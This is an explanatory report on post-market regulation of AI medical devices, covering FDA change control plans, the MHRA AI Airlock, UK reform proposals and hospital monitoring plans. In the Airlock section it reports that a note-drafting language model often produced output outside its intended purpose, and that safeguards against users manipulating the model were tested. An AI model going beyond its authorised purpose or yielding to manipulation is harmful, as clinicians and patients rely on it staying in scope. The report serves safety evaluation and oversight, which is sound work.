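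A supplier that changes an authorised device has to judge whether the change is significant. If it is, the supplier normally goes back to the regulator or the certifying body before releasing it. This works for a product that changes every few years, but some AI models retrain in batches or continuously, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023). If every update needed a typical 510(k) review of about five months, a supplier making one change at a time could release only two a year. It would then have a reason to leave a known fault in place, or to persuade itself that the fix was minor.

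### Agreeing on updates in advance

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lists the changes a supplier expects to make to a device after it is authorised. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. The supplier submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The supplier can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

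| Part of the plan | What the supplier writes | For the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it, and whether every hospital gets it | Retrain the algorithm on images from two named models of portable machine |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how the supplier will release the update and tell users | Test on 1,000 cancers and 5,000 clear images that the developers have never used. Sensitivity must not fall on any type of machine |
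| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results for patients too ill to stand. Retraining could make the tool worse on older machines, so the protocol tests those too |

If the retrained version passes, the supplier can release it and tell the hospitals what changed. If it fails, the supplier can't release it under the plan. Using the tool on children or letting it remove apparently clear images from the radiologists' list would fall outside the plan because either would change the intended use. Retraining on a third portable machine would also fall outside it, even though the engineers would do the same work, because the FDA never reviewed that change.

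If the plan's pass mark lets each version lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity against the version before it, a tool that started at 90% could be at 85% after five updates without ever failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised prevents this. The test set also has to be large, because a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed among 200 cancers.

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA have agreed on five principles for these plans, set out in the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Under the EU's AI Act, changes similarly don't count as substantial modifications if the supplier specified them in advance and documented them at its first assessment, but these provisions do not yet apply to medical devices.

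Only about one in six of the 168 public summaries in the study of 2024 authorisations mentioned a plan. It is hard to say whether the policy has changed how many devices the FDA authorises, because the yearly total was already growing before plans existed. A plan also spares a supplier later applications, so a successful policy could reduce repeat clearances while encouraging new products. The number of updates made under plans and the time from finding a fault to fixing it would be better measures, but the FDA's public list of devices includes neither.

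A hospital should ask whether a product has a plan and read it before signing. The FDA's agreement to the plan lets the supplier make the planned updates without a new application, but only the contract can give the hospital a say in when they arrive.

### What the AI Airlock found

Britain has been trying the same idea in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator and a company test how the rules would work for a real product, under controlled conditions and before the law changes.

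The AI Airlock pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Philips, AutoMedica, OncoFlow and Newton's Tree finished it, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). Newton's Tree sells a service that monitors other companies' AI devices for changes in performance. The MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) reported that a fifth participant, Lenus Stratify, withdrew. Phase 2 ran for the following year with seven products chosen from 51 applications.

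The most useful result for hospitals came from TORTUS, the note-drafting tool, whose supplier tested two safety controls offline and then on real consultations. The control that removes invented content worked in both settings. The control against users who try to manipulate the language model greatly reduced out-of-scope output offline but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick the tool. A supplier's excellent test results can therefore be accurate but concern a problem that hardly ever happens in practice.

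Without active controls, about 39% of real notes contained output outside the tool's intended purpose, compared with 20% with controls on. The control against manipulation made no significant difference in real use, so it presumably contributed little to the improvement. One note in five is still a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its purpose. The results also suggest that a disclaimer in the manual does little to restrain a language model, as the supplier itself concluded.

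An NHS team tested a complete change plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts patient summaries. The plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. The team continuously monitors measures such as invented content and completeness, and stops an update if a score on any of them misses its threshold. The team also used another language model to grade the summaries, but found that this could not replace checks by clinicians.

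Experts at a February 2026 workshop were more cautious than the plan. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, they thought refined prompts could usually go in a plan, but a switch to another version of the underlying model usually could not. The NHS team would treat such a switch as major or minor depending on how closely the two models are related. The workshop's view seems safer for now, because a supplier often can't see how another company built its new model, and the effects may appear only in use. Participants also thought that no change belongs in a plan unless someone can monitor its effects.

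A change can be significant even if the model stays the same. For example, DeepX AI sells a tool that helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for possible cancer. Removing the clinician's confirmation of the result would change the risk considerably without altering the algorithm. Small changes can also add up, and participants wanted plans to specify when a series of minor updates triggers a full review.

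These findings come from a handful of companies that volunteered and ran their own tests, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. An outside evaluation found that participants valued the programme and most consistently asked for clearer official guidance.

### The British reform

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. In its call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN. Such respondents tend to have strong views, but the Commission reached much the same conclusion.

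To extend regulation over a product's whole life, it recommended, among other things:

- staged authorisation, which permits limited, supervised use while the supplier gathers evidence for full authorisation
- a legal way for suppliers to get planned changes authorised in advance
- continuous monitoring of AI devices, with more regular reports on their performance
- a public search tool for safety information about each device, including adverse incidents
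- fines and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA
- a clear division of duties between suppliers, hospitals, professionals and regulators, written into contracts
- a toolbox that helps hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a particular product.

Ministers accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. However, the government has promised only to explore staged authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), and the roadmap for all 44 is not due until spring 2027. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, but as of 5 December the draft does not seem to have been published.

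Draft regulations that amend the 2002 device rules would give change plans a legal basis in Great Britain. Once an approved body had agreed to a plan, the supplier could make the changes in it without full recertification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the government proposed to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and expects them to take effect in June 2027, with a three-year transition for general medical devices.

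The draft provisions cover only products that an approved body oversees, so they exclude self-declared Class I devices and software that isn't a device. The X-ray tool, probably in Class IIa, could have a plan, but the note-drafting assistant could not, even though the language model behind it may change more often than the X-ray algorithm. For the assistant, the hospitals would have to rely on their contract and their own checks.

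The third phase of the Airlock has three years of funding and will focus on monitoring devices after sale. The MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November, but its *AI Airlock* page has described phase 3 as still open for applications.

### The case for and against early supervised use

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the "L-plates" on British learner drivers' cars. HTN reports that suppliers might go through this process in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

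Nobody has yet specified the route, so this example is hypothetical. The assistant's supplier adds its panel of suggested diagnoses and wants to try it at two of the five hospitals before it has the evidence for full authorisation.

The main argument for allowing this is that some evidence can only be gathered in live use. The TORTUS tests showed how much offline results can differ from real ones, and old records cannot show how a doctor responds to an unexpected suggestion. Patients might also benefit years earlier, particularly where they would otherwise wait a long time for a specialist. The present system already lets weakly tested products through because many suppliers certify their own Class I devices, whereas a supervised stage would at least require someone to review the results.

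The argument against approval with conditions is that patients would bear the risk of a tool that has not finished its tests, and many would not know. The Commission wants patients to know when staff use AI in their care, but knowing does not give them a choice. Supervision also weakens with time, because a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions is a worse safeguard than one who has seen five. It would therefore weaken just as the tool approached full authorisation.

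Proper supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time. To be reasonably confident that the panel makes a dangerous suggestion in no more than one consultation in 2,000, the hospitals would need about 6,000 consultations without one. Ten doctors who each see 20 patients a day would get through them in 30 clinic days, but an independent clinician who spent ten minutes checking each consultation would need 1,000 hours. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test was whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed (the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)).

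Results from capable providers could also overstate how safe a tool would be elsewhere. Hospitals that qualify will have stronger IT departments and more safety staff than most, so good results there would not show that the tool is safe in a hospital with one overworked safety officer.

Withdrawing a tool is the hardest problem. Many hospitals kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after researchers had found that it performed poorly. Participants at the Airlock workshop thought that going back to working without AI could be unrealistic, because hospitals adapt their staffing and workflows to a tool. A regulator may therefore hesitate to end a trial when hospitals have come to depend on the tool.

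Early use seems defensible if errors show up quickly, staff can still work the old way, and permission ends on a fixed date unless the supplier shows that the tool is beneficial. Without an end date, someone would have to prove harm to get the tool removed. The diagnosis panel might meet all three conditions in a general clinic, where a patient can return if the first diagnosis is wrong. It would be a poor candidate for early use in an emergency department.

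### What recalls show

In American law, a recall can be a correction as well as a removal, so a software patch for a dangerous fault counts. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most affected products for which the supplier had reported no clinical validation.

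The early timing of the recalls suggests that ordinary use exposes faults that testing before sale missed, so a hospital that buys a newly authorised tool should watch it most closely in the first year. The link between recalls and validation is weaker evidence, because recalls were concentrated among publicly traded companies, which may have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to report it.

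About 6% of the devices had a recall, but others may also have had faults that nobody noticed, since a tumour missed by software looks much like one missed by a radiologist. In Britain, respondents to the Commission's call for evidence described under-reporting and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems to the MHRA (see HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)).

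A recall also creates work for hospitals. If the X-ray tool's supplier announces that one version misread images from a certain machine, the five hospitals need a list of the affected patients. They can produce it in an afternoon if they recorded the software version and machine with every result. Otherwise they may have to review everyone X-rayed during the affected period.

### What to settle before go-live

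British device law has required suppliers to monitor their products more systematically since 2025. Hospitals still need their own monitoring, because a supplier can't see most of what happens to a hospital's patients.

The committee can make monitoring a condition of approval, which means deciding these points before anyone switches the tool on:

| | X-ray tool | Note-drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
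| Monitoring measures | Images without a result, flags a week, share of cancers flagged each quarter | Errors in a monthly sample of notes checked against recordings, time spent reviewing drafts, amount edited |
| Alarm thresholds | Weekly flags outside the normal range, or fewer than 216 flagged out of 250 cancers | Any dangerous error in a signed note, or review time down by a third since the first month |
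| Version log | Software version, flagging threshold and X-ray machine for each result | Product version, language model and note template, with the date of each change |
| Fallback | Reading list in its usual order | Typing or dictation, with enough clinic time for it |
| Power to switch off | The radiologist on duty at each site, at any hour | The clinical safety officer for everyone, and each doctor for their own clinics |

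The figures for the X-ray tool come from the rates assumed in planning the pilot. One of the two largest hospitals takes about 577 chest X-rays a week, and the tool would flag about 91. If only chance affected that number, it would stay between 73 and 109 in about 19 weeks out of 20. If every hospital set its alarm at the equivalent range, the group would get a false alarm about once a month, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Widening the range to 65 to 117, and the other hospitals' ranges to match, would cut false alarms to about one every year and a half. Real weeks vary more than chance predicts because winter brings more chest infections, so the hospitals should adjust their ranges using data from silent running.

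The weekly number of flags is good for revealing a broken connection or a badly configured machine, but almost useless for finding missed cancers. That hospital sees about six lung cancers a week, so if the tool missed them all, the count would fall by about five, which is too few to trigger an alert.

To detect missed cancers, the group has to compare the tool's flags with later diagnoses. The five hospitals see about 250 lung cancers a quarter, and a tool with 90% sensitivity should flag about 225. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would flag only about 200, and a count of 216 or lower is unlikely to be due to chance. But some diagnoses take six months to arrive. If sensitivity fell on the first day of a quarter, the hospitals might not confirm it until nine months later, after about 75 extra cancers had gone unflagged. A radiologist would still have read each of those images, but later than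 if the tool had flagged it.

The hospitals can keep a fixed set of about 1,000 past X-rays from patients with lung cancer, where the supplier can't access them, and run every new version on it before release. This check gives a result the same day and would catch an update that made the algorithm worse. It can't catch a change in patients or machines, so the group still needs the weekly and quarterly figures.

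A statistically clear change isn't always important. In a year of 100,000 X-rays, a rise in the flag rate from 15.75% to 16.25% would be far too large to attribute to chance, but would add only one or two flags a day in total across five hospitals. The Airlock's participants repeatedly met this problem, and the MHRA recommends that suppliers justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

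Monitoring the assistant also means monitoring doctors. Shorter reviews and fewer edits are as hard to interpret as they were in the pilot, so the table pairs them with a sample of notes checked against recordings. Doctors may reasonably worry that managers will use review times to judge them, and are more likely to cooperate if the hospitals publish only group figures.

The hospitals should rehearse the fallback. They could turn the X-ray tool off for half a day each quarter, without warning the radiologists, and check whether the list returns to its usual order and whether anyone waits longer. For the assistant, they could check whether a clinic still finishes on time when doctors type their own notes. The supplier may be unable to restore an older version of software that it hosts itself, and British clinical safety standards and device law leave it unclear who has to keep a service running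 when a tool fails. The contract should cover both points.

Finally, the committee can give its own approval an end date. For example, permission for the X-ray tool could lapse after 12 months unless the lead radiologist presents the year's results, so that someone has to look at them.
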